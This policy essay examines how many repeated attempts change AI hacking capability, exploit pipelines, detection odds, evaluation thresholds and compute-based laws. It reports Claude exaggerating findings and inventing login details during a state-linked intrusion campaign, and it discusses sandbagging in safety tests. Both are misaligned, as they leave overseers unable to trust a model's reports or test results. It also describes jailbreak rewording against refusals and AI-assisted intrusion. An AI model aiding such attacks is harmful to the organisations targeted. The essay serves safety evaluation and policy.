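In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6, if both made the same number of attempts. Opus succeeded only twice, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to several hundred. Fort guessed that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as Opus. At that price, if their attempts used similar numbers of tokens, Mythos Preview would be cheaper per exploit as well as faster. Each exploit would cost about 18 times as much with Opus at a ratio of 90, and five times as much at a ratio of 25.

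Anthropic's other comparison is less conclusive. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each run caused. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained control of none. On its own, that result is compatible with Mythos Preview having a success rate only about three times as high. The older models came much closer on simple crashes. They caused 150 to 175 at the lowest grade and about 100 at the next, while Mythos Preview caused 595 across the two grades.

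Expert guidance can make up part of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview needed no guidance. The gap between the models therefore matters most to attackers who lack the skill to guide the weaker one.

Fort's experiments on exploits went no further than written plans. After Fort told them which of the system's defences were missing, the small models correctly explained why the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part of the exploit. Several suggested other approaches, but Fort didn't test them. Fort suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie in this step, and agrees that the results don't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

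Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some early comparisons showed the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

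In June, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, among the new tests on which models still had room to improve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026).

Repetition didn't remove every limit for Mythos Preview either. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine but hadn't turned any of them into a working exploit. It did write exploits for *local privilege escalation*, which give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it.

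### 948 Linux exploits for $1.2 million

Seven months later, OpenAI tried local privilege escalation on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes an automatic pipeline with separate stages for finding flaws, confirming them, assessing whether an attacker could exploit them and writing patches. One run cost $1.2 million and confirmed and wrote patches for 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

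The pipeline identified 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 55% of them. At least ten of the techniques it used were new, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Its budget was enormous compared with that of AISLE's scan, but it produced finished exploits and proposed repairs instead of a list of suspected flaws.

OpenAI ran the same setup with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny reports that Sol exploited 166 flaws, less than a fifth as many as the newer model. Sol's cost per exploit would be the same as the newer model's if its run cost about $210,000, but to reach 948 exploits, it would have to succeed on hundreds of flaws where it had failed.

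How many extra runs this would take depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty for Sol. The table treats the 1,724 flaws as the full set, so Sol exploits 9.6% of them in one run and needs to reach 55%. The middle row uses the exponent from the earlier example, and the last row uses the one Meir and colleagues estimated for the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The final column shows the most each run could cost for the total to stay within $1.2 million.

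| Spread of difficulty | Runs needed to reach 948 exploits | Highest affordable cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally hard | 8 | $150,000 |
| Exponent of 0.3 | about 33 | $36,000 |
| Exponent of 0.12 | about 570 | $2,100 |

The last row shows how hard it would be to match the stronger model through repetition. The calculation also assumes that Sol has some chance of succeeding on every flaw. If it had no chance on more than 776 of the 1,724, no number of attempts would bring it to 948.

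But an attacker doesn't need 948 ways to take over a Linux machine. One is enough, and Sol found 166. The advantage of the stronger model is greatest for defenders, who want to repair every flaw. It matters to attackers mainly after defenders have fixed the flaws that weaker models can exploit. (Sol was a recent frontier model, so its result doesn't show what a small open-weight model would do with the same setup.)

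The claim that only frontier models pose cyber risk is largely true for exploit development when a new frontier model appears. An untrained attacker with the best model can do things that would take an impractical number of attempts with older ones. But on this evidence the advantage lasts months, not years, and it is smaller for experts and for attackers who will accept any working exploit.

### When failed attempts alert the defender

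An attacker can search for flaws and write exploits offline, on their own copy of the software. On a live network, a suspicious login or a crashed server can alert its operators, who may then block the attacker and repair the weakness.

Suppose that each attempt on a live system succeeds with chance p, alerts the defender with chance d, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose also that an alert ends the attack. Let S be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The next attempt either succeeds, with probability p, or leaves the attacker where they started, with probability 1 − p − d. So

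S = p + (1 − p − d)S

which gives

S = p/(p + d)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of triggering an alert (d), the attacker eventually succeeds only 9% of the time. On average, a success or an alert ends the attack after 91 attempts. Offline, the same success rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success within three thousand attempts. A larger budget of attempts doesn't help on the live system, because the attacker usually gets caught long before using it up.

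| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% chance of an alert | 1% chance of an alert | 10% chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

An attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected depends only on the ratio of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to d, the chance that it is detected. Making a tenth as many detectable mistakes therefore helps the attacker as much as succeeding ten times as often. Alerts limit what repeated attempts can achieve, just as a verifier that accepts wrong answers does.

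Detection may be much more likely than 1% per attempt. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only 52% of the time. If each attempt had a 48% chance of alerting the defender, even a model that succeeded in 40% of attempts would eventually succeed only 45% of the time, so repetition would add only about five percentage points.

The ceiling applies to each target separately. An attacker who has a 9% chance against each one and moves on after every alert has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one of 32 similar but unrelated targets. That takes at most about 2,900 attempts on average, nearly as many as the offline search. Detection therefore protects a particular organisation much better than it protects organisations in general. The calculation assumes that the targets don't share warnings, which would make later attempts harder.

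Attackers can also reduce the number of live attempts by preparing offline. If the target uses software that anybody can download or buy, they can look for a flaw and test an exploit on their own copy until it works reliably. They can make thousands of cheap attempts with a weak model at this stage and appear on the real network only once. But they can't copy everything, because the target's passwords, settings and monitoring are mostly unknown until they get in. An agent has to deal with those correctly the first time.

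OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits cover one step of an intrusion. They help an attacker who already has an account on a machine take full control of it. Getting that account, moving to other machines and avoiding detection are separate problems, and a model that does well at taking full control may not be able to solve them.

### Which models real attackers have used

Attackers were using AI well before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for the most important decisions. It also noted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which left people with more to check.

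This campaign used one of the best models available in 2025, which is now well behind the frontier. On AISI's simulated network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 later got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the campaign. An attacker could therefore probably attempt something similar today with an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or switch off. Targeting many organisations also fits the arithmetic above, since a low success rate against each of thirty can still produce a few break-ins.

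Attackers have also used much weaker models. Google reported in the same month that Russian state hackers had deployed malware in Ukraine that, while running, requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Wei and colleagues improved this same open-weight model with less than $36 of computing. In the attack, the model didn't find new flaws and produced only short, routine commands that a person could have written in advance. The case shows that a weak model can be useful in a real attack, but not that repeated sampling had made it more capable.

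Public cases probably overstate the share of attacks that use frontier models. Companies can report misuse of the models they run for customers, as Anthropic did, but investigators may never learn which open-weight model an attacker ran on a private machine.

Weaker models have already contributed to serious harm in full intrusions, so the claim that only frontier models pose a risk is wrong if it means that weaker ones can't. The claim is closer to the truth for an attack on one well-defended organisation, where the attacker may get only a few attempts and each must get many steps right. Frontier models have their greatest advantage in these attacks because repeated attempts can help a weak model so little.

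### What defenders gain from many attempts

Defenders can search their own software offline without setting off alarms. They often have the source code and know how the system should behave. Once they fix a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model the attacker uses. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as automated testing tools did, but they warn that attackers could benefit first.

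The main obstacle is that flaws take much longer to repair than to find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic was paying security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them on. These professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, which suggests that defenders could eventually need less checking. OpenAI's pipeline also writes the repair, but a maintainer still has to review it and users have to install it.

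Much of the real harm comes from flaws that maintainers have already fixed but that remain on machines nobody has updated. A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to choose the ones it might be able to exploit. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Attackers don't need to discover such flaws, so a stronger model mainly shortens the time users have to install the update.

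The flaws that small models find most easily are the most urgent to repair. GPT-OSS-20b, one of the smallest models in AISLE's tests, detected the 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, which is enough time for an attacker to scan the same code four times at monthly intervals. If each scan had a two-in-three chance of noticing the flaw, the attacker would have a 99% chance of finding it within four scans. If each scan had a one-in-a-thousand chance, that would fall to 0.4%. A moderately serious flaw that any small model notices may therefore deserve attention before a worse one that took a frontier model a thousand attempts to find.

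Repeated scanning with cheap models is a sensible first step for defenders, whether or not they have access to the best model. For projects as closely watched as curl, much of that work may already be done. The benefit is smaller for old devices and abandoned software, because nobody will fix the flaws a scan finds, and attackers can keep trying as long as the machines stay connected.

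## What many attempts mean for safety policies built on capability thresholds

An evaluator testing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability has to choose how many attempts to give it. Experiments so far show that this choice can determine the result. A policy that defines the dangerous ability but not the number of attempts therefore leaves part of its threshold undefined.

### What the policies ask of evaluators

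Companies call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most complete rules for it. Evaluators should approximate everything the attacker in a given scenario could get out of the model. They test the model at its most capable settings, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also allow for fine-tuning (further training on the dangerous tasks). OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

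But the framework doesn't specify a number of attempts or a budget. An evaluator could comply by making one attempt per task or ten thousand, as long as OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the highest hacking threshold.

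The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. For a training run that cost $100 million, such a rule would pay for 100,000 attempts at $10 each. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because, it said, specific methods go out of date, and promised instead to match the efforts of likely attackers. The May 2025 version required researchers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, including scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to consider a new assessment after six months of progress in elicitation, even if the model hadn't changed.

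The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains no such standard. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months describing its evaluations and their results, and in some cases to have outsiders review the report. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not hacking.

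Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels and on tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In April, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to an update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new levels an improvement but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

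*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, including these three. They agree on the principle of matching a realistic attacker, but that could mean ten attempts or a million.

### The same model on both sides of a line

Published evaluations already use different numbers of attempts, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, uses at least three methods to evaluate hacking.

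On CVE-Bench, where a model attacks web applications with known flaws, OpenAI ran each task three times and reported the average success rate of a single attempt. It wanted to measure consistency because an attacker who needs many attempts pays more and is easier to detect. ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, instead pools five runs. It divides each exploit into 16 abilities, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and credits the model with every ability it showed in at least one run. To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol search well-protected software for days, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel.

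Each method suits some purpose, but the scores aren't comparable. Pooling runs can credit a model with a set of abilities that it never showed together. For example, if each run showed a random half of the 16 abilities, five runs would together cover 97% of them on average.

The number of attempts allowed can change whether a model crosses a capability threshold. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. If a policy set its threshold at 60%, the same Sol model would be below it with one attempt and above it with four. Astra would be above it either way. The number of attempts matters most for models near the threshold, which are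 the ones the policy has to classify.

### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100. If its true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates below 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1%, the model would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts at the same task would have a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once.

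If a model fails all n attempts at a task, evaluators can rule out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The table shows the chance of success that an attacker could still have with 1,000 independent attempts.

| Test runs, all failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically certain |
| 100 | 3% | practically certain |
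| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker will, and sees no success, has ruled out very little. To be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs to see no success in about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. This multiple is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 0.95, so it is the same however many attempts the attacker makes.

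Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. AISI's longest attempts at hacking tasks cost $10 each on average, so that many runs would cost $300,000 for a single task. On AISI's simulated company network, where a run costs $85, they would cost $2.6 million.

If an evaluator instead ran the model once on each of 30,000 representative tasks and it failed every time, this would show that its *average* success rate is below 1 in 10,000. That average is what matters if an attacker will take any target. It gives almost no information about a particular target, against which the model could succeed half the time. An evaluator worried about a spy with one chosen victim therefore has to repeat the same task, while one worried about criminals who attack at random should try as many different tasks as possible.

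All this assumes that the model tries. OpenAI's framework treats *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use, as a problem to investigate. If elicitation can't overcome it, the framework proposes a cautious upper estimate. Refusals can also lower test scores. In some biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper limit on performance. No such correction exists when a model answers but quietly does worse than it could.

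### Forecasting from fewer runs

Few companies will pay for 30,000 runs of every dangerous task, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. Kazdan and colleagues developed one for benchmarks. The obvious approach, fitting a curve to pass@k at small k and extending it, gives unreliable forecasts when data are scarce. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, but a standard fit treats them as independent.

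Kazdan and colleagues instead work with the number of successes on each problem. They assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, find the parameters a and b that best explain the counts, and calculate pass@k from them for any k. They also give more attempts to the hard problems, since results on a problem that the model solves half the time are little help in predicting what a huge number of attempts would add. They found that this predicted the results of much heavier sampling more accurately than the standard fits, using a fraction of the compute.

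The forecasts suit averages over many problems. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.3, 48% of problems are unsolved after 100 attempts and 6% after 100,000. An evaluator who mistakenly used 0.25 or 0.35 would forecast 8.5% or 4.3% unsolved after 100,000 attempts, which is a tolerable error. But a safety threshold may concern one task, such as breaking into one kind of system, and an evaluator can't tell from a correct average whether that task is among the last 6%. The method also can't detect a ceiling just beyond the range of the data.

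*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a company may test a model with a few thousand requests before release, and then users send it billions. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test request, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so an evaluator can forecast it for far more requests than anyone has tested. The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more requests. The method is most useful against attackers who keep rewording their requests, because it looks for the worst request among many, whereas repeated sampling repeats one request many times.

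For long tasks, evaluators can also measure each stage separately. If a task has four stages and a model gets through each in 10% of attempts, a few hundred runs per stage are enough to measure the four rates, which multiply to an overall success rate of 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of runs. Alternatively, an expert can watch the agent, ask for several drafts of each next step and pick the best. The evaluator then estimates how likely the agent would have been to follow the same path without help.

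Both methods tend to underestimate how often an agent succeeds. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared their estimates with success rates from direct sampling. Splitting tasks into stages gave estimates that were too low on many realistic tasks, partly because agents don't always follow the stages the evaluator expected. The expert-guided estimates were too low on every task, and by a wider margin.

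For example, suppose the expert picks one of ten drafts at each of five steps, and the estimate treats each choice as a one-in-ten event. The estimated success rate is then 1 in 100,000. If half of the drafts at each step would have worked equally well, the true rate is 1 in 32. Underestimating is the worst kind of error for a safety test because it makes a capable model look safe. Expert guidance can still show that a task is within reach and which steps hold the model back, but a low estimate from it shouldn't count as evidence that the model is below a threshold.

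### Where attackers can check their results

Thousands of attempts are worth testing only if an attacker could make use of them. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 has very different implications for hacking than for biological weapons, mainly because the two differ in what an attacker needs to recognise the one success.

In hacking, tests with large budgets are realistic for finding flaws and writing exploits, because attackers can do both offline. For attacks on live networks, the success rate of a single attempt and the chance of detection matter more. OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by single attempts, which fits attacks on live networks. Its long search for exploits in protected software fits offline work.

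In AI research, results are sometimes easy to check. A program that is supposed to run faster can be timed in minutes, and a small model trained with a new method can be tested within hours. But testing whether the method still works in a very large model may take an expensive training run, and deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing is largely a matter of judgement.

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This limit makes it possible to calculate how many attempts the threshold allows. If an attempt at a research task costs 1% of what a person would charge, and checking is free, the model can stay within the limit with a success rate of only 0.2%, or 500 attempts per success. The number of attempts allowed falls sharply if a person has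 to check each one. If checking takes 5% as long as doing the task, the required success rate rises to 1.2%, or about 83 attempts per success. If checking takes half as long, it rises to about 10%, or 10 attempts per success.

OpenAI defines its highest threshold for AI research partly by time. For instance, a model reaches it by bringing about an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. Running attempts in parallel adds cost but hardly any time, so a model could cross this threshold through repeated attempts even if their cost kept it from crossing Anthropic's.

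Repeated sampling helps less with biological weapons. A model can produce a thousand suggestions in an hour, but neither it nor an untrained person can tell which ones would work. Testing them is slow and expensive, and may endanger the person doing it or alert the authorities. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the GPT-5.6 card. Because experiments are expensive and errors accumulate from step to step, one step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project. OpenAI therefore expects a real change in ability only when success rates per step are fairly high, so it set the warning line for one of its tests at 30% instead of near zero.

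This makes single-attempt reliability a better measure of danger in biology than pass@1,000, but the difference may not last. A model that gets better at judging suggestions can make weak suggestions useful, even if the model producing them doesn't improve. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons already accounts for this by including verification among the jobs the AI would have to do for a weapons team.

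### Heavy sampling as an early warning

Companies have another reason to test a model with many attempts, even where no attacker would make that many. A task that today's model completes once in a thousand attempts may be one that its successor completes every time. If so, a company can sample its current model heavily to learn what later models will be able to do, and prepare safeguards before it needs them.

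The half-life model, in which an agent with half-life h completes tasks of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), gives a rough idea of how much warning to expect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in N attempts, the evaluator needs a success rate of about 3/N, which is the rate for tasks of length

t = h × log₂(N/3)

The next models will succeed at these tasks in half of their attempts once h reaches t. For illustration, the table uses a doubling time of four months for h.

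| Attempts at today's model | Success rate that they reveal | Doublings until the rate is 50% | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 4 | 1 | 4 months |
| 48 | 1 in 16 | 2 | 8 months |
| 768 | 1 in 256 | 3 | 12 months |
| 197,000 | 1 in 65,536 | 4 | 16 months |

The first few dozen attempts provide most of the warning. Going from 768 attempts to 197,000 adds only four months. Under this model, an evaluator has good reason to make fifty attempts instead of five, but much less reason to make a hundred thousand.

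The method would have worked for Firefox exploits. With ten attempts, an evaluator would almost certainly have seen no exploit by Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it couldn't write one. But it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which showed that it already had the ability, though it rarely succeeded, before Mythos Preview succeeded regularly. Changes from reinforcement learning should be predictable in the same way, since in small models it mostly makes rare successes common.

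SRE-Bench is less encouraging, because GPT-5.6 Sol's three extra attempts closed only 40% of the gap to GPT-6 Astra's first attempt. If the trend follows a power law, Sol would need around 190 attempts per task to reach 88%, but that estimate is weak because it rests on two data points. CurveShift similarly found that on hard tasks, older models' results over ten attempts predicted little of what newer models did in one.

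The hardest test of these policies began on July 9, 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to produce a complete exploit of Critical severity in days of well-funded searching. On September 1, 54 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. Anyone who looked only at Sol's complete exploits would have had no warning that a model was about to reach this level.

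Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control over some of the programs it attacked, in one case through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to turn into a crash. OpenAI concluded that Sol searched broadly enough but lacked the judgement to decide which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into controlled access. If a model fails because it lacks one necessary skill, running more attempts won't show how close it is to acquiring that skill, but the stage at which its attempts stop might.

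A success in several hundred attempts is good evidence that a later model will succeed regularly, but several hundred failures don't show that the next model will fail, especially if the attempts are getting further than they used to. A company that uses heavy sampling as an early warning should therefore record how far each attempt got. It still has to test the next model during training, which is how OpenAI caught Astra in August.

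### Thresholds for a named attacker

Many of these difficulties arise because policies define thresholds by whether a model can or can't do something. Policies could instead define them by cost, so that a model crosses a threshold if a certain kind of attacker could expect to succeed with it within a certain budget.

Existing policies partly account for an attacker's resources. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk is that the harm could not already be caused with older tools at that scale, by that kind of attacker, or "for that cost". Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of people who have recently finished doctorates. Neither company converts its description into a number of attempts.

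The conversion is fairly easy for attacks that people can prepare offline. An attacker with budget B who pays c for each attempt, including the check, can make B/c attempts. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs a success rate of about 3c/B per attempt. An evaluator needs B/c failures in a row to rule that rate out, so if attempts cost both sides the same, the test costs B. Ruling out even a 5% chance of success would cost 58 times as much. The table uses $10 per attempt.

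| Attacker's budget | Attempts | Rate needed for a 95% chance | Test to rule out a 95% chance | Test to rule out a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 30 | 10% | $300 | $18,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | $10,000 | $580,000 |
| $10 million | 1 million | 0.0003% | $10 million | $580 million |

A large AI company can easily test a task as thoroughly as a lone criminal could attempt it, and at some expense as thoroughly as a small gang could. It can't run as many attempts as a government's hackers could, so for them it has to rely on forecasts, on how far its own attempts get, or on the assumption that the model can help them and that safeguards are needed now. It might be sensible to test directly for poorly funded attackers and presume that the model is dangerous in the hands of well-funded ones.

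For attacks on live systems the budget matters less, and the threshold should use the ratio of the success rate to the detection rate.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its fixed rule also applies to cost thresholds, because prices and methods change quickly. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts, so an old test no longer covers an attacker with that budget. That is a reason to update the number rather than omit it. If a company published the number of attempts per task, the cost of each attempt, and the highest success rate consistent with the failures it observed, outsiders could recalculate the result whenever prices fell. They can't do that if the company says only that the model is below the threshold.

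### After the weights are public

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still act when a safety test turns out to have been too optimistic. In tests with prompts designed to get past safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards, someone who tried ten wordings would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI can see the ten requests, and it says it monitors high-risk users across conversations and applies stricter limits to their accounts. It can also ban an account or withdraw the model.

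The formula for attacks on live systems, p/(p + d), also applies here, where p is the chance that a request gets through and d is the chance that it gets the user banned. When the weights are public, d is zero, so any p above zero gives a 100% chance of eventual success, and only the cost of the attempts limits the attacker.

OpenAI tried to account for this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they feared an attacker would. For biology they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for hacking they trained it on practice challenges. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below the High level in both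 areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a much stronger test than asking an unmodified model to do something harmful and recording the refusal. But it can't show how the models would do with the budgets and tools of later years. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds when attempts can be repeated, since o3 found a serious, unknown Linux flaw in Heelan's repeated runs.

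Within a year, people were using gpt-oss in ways that a test in 2025 could hardly have covered. For example, Fort's successes with it on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws came partly from a scanner that AISLE built only in 2026. These results show that a model can become more useful after its training ends. They don't prove that releasing gpt-oss was a mistake, since defenders produced them and other open models could do much the same.

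Lower computing prices and better instructions compound after release. Suppose that at release an attempt costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds, so a success costs $10,000 on average. If the price of computing then halves and better instructions triple the success rate, a success costs about $1,700. Repeating both improvements brings it below $300. The developer of an open-weight model can't reverse any of this, whereas the developer of a closed model could respond at each step.

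In hacking, an old model also becomes less useful to attackers over time, because defenders repair the flaws it can find. Newer open models will overtake it, so it will add little to the danger. Both effects help less where nobody can patch the weakness, as with the human body. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to test for the number of attempts an attacker will be able to afford in several years. If attempts are likely to be ten times cheaper by then, ruling out an attacker with the same budget takes ten times as many test runs today.

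## What many attempts mean for rules based on training compute

Capability tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can run them until a model exists. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States therefore use a simpler measure, training compute, to decide which models need closer attention. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, so it leaves out the computing power that repeated sampling uses.

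### Which operations count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk big enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this threshold is a proxy for capability, since models trained with that much compute probably match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on other criteria.

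The EU total is cumulative, so later rounds of training add to it. It also includes compute used to run a model to produce training data, as Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), but not compute used to run it to answer questions or attack a network.

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't estimate the original model's training compute and that model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. These guidelines aren't legally binding. Repeated sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't a modification, however many samples are taken.

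California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not include ordinary use. Legislators wrote in the act's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that future models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

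New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill had two tests, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, so, as in California, computing used to run a model won't count. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also assigns the heaviest duties based on a developer's revenue instead of its computing.

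### A billion tokens on one chip

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b shows how small a sampling campaign is next to these numbers. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a billion tokens take

2 × 5.1 billion × 1 billion ≈ 10^19 FLOP

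That is one millionth of the EU threshold and one ten-millionth of California's. The estimate leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which could make the total a few times larger for very long attempts, but it would still be far below both thresholds.

A billion tokens is enough for a thousand attempts of a million tokens each, or for 20 attempts as long as AISI's longest hacking runs. Even a thousand of those long runs would take only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/20,000 of the EU threshold.

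The campaign also needs very little hardware. The model fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, such as an H100. At 10^14 operations a second, about a tenth of the chip's top speed, it would generate a billion tokens in 28 hours. Renting the chip for that long would cost less than $130 at the price in Wei and colleagues' experiments. At the same speed, the chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^25 operations.

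The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. At 100 tokens a second, one such machine would take about four months to generate a billion tokens, and ten would take twelve days.

Adding the compute used to run a model to the legal total wouldn't solve the problem, because the total would then mostly measure how popular the model is. People would have to generate about a quadrillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b before its use alone reached 10^25 FLOP. A chatbot service with 300 million users, each generating 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that in eleven months, but a criminal making a thousand attempts would hardly change the total.

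### Trading training for running

The laws don't count the compute used to run a model, which matters only if running a weak model many times can match a model with more training. Epoch AI's Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could cut training compute to a tenth and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run the model. Ord adds that the gains often stopped after the compute used to run the model had grown by a few factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists repeated sampling with verification and step-by-step reasoning as ways to make this trade.

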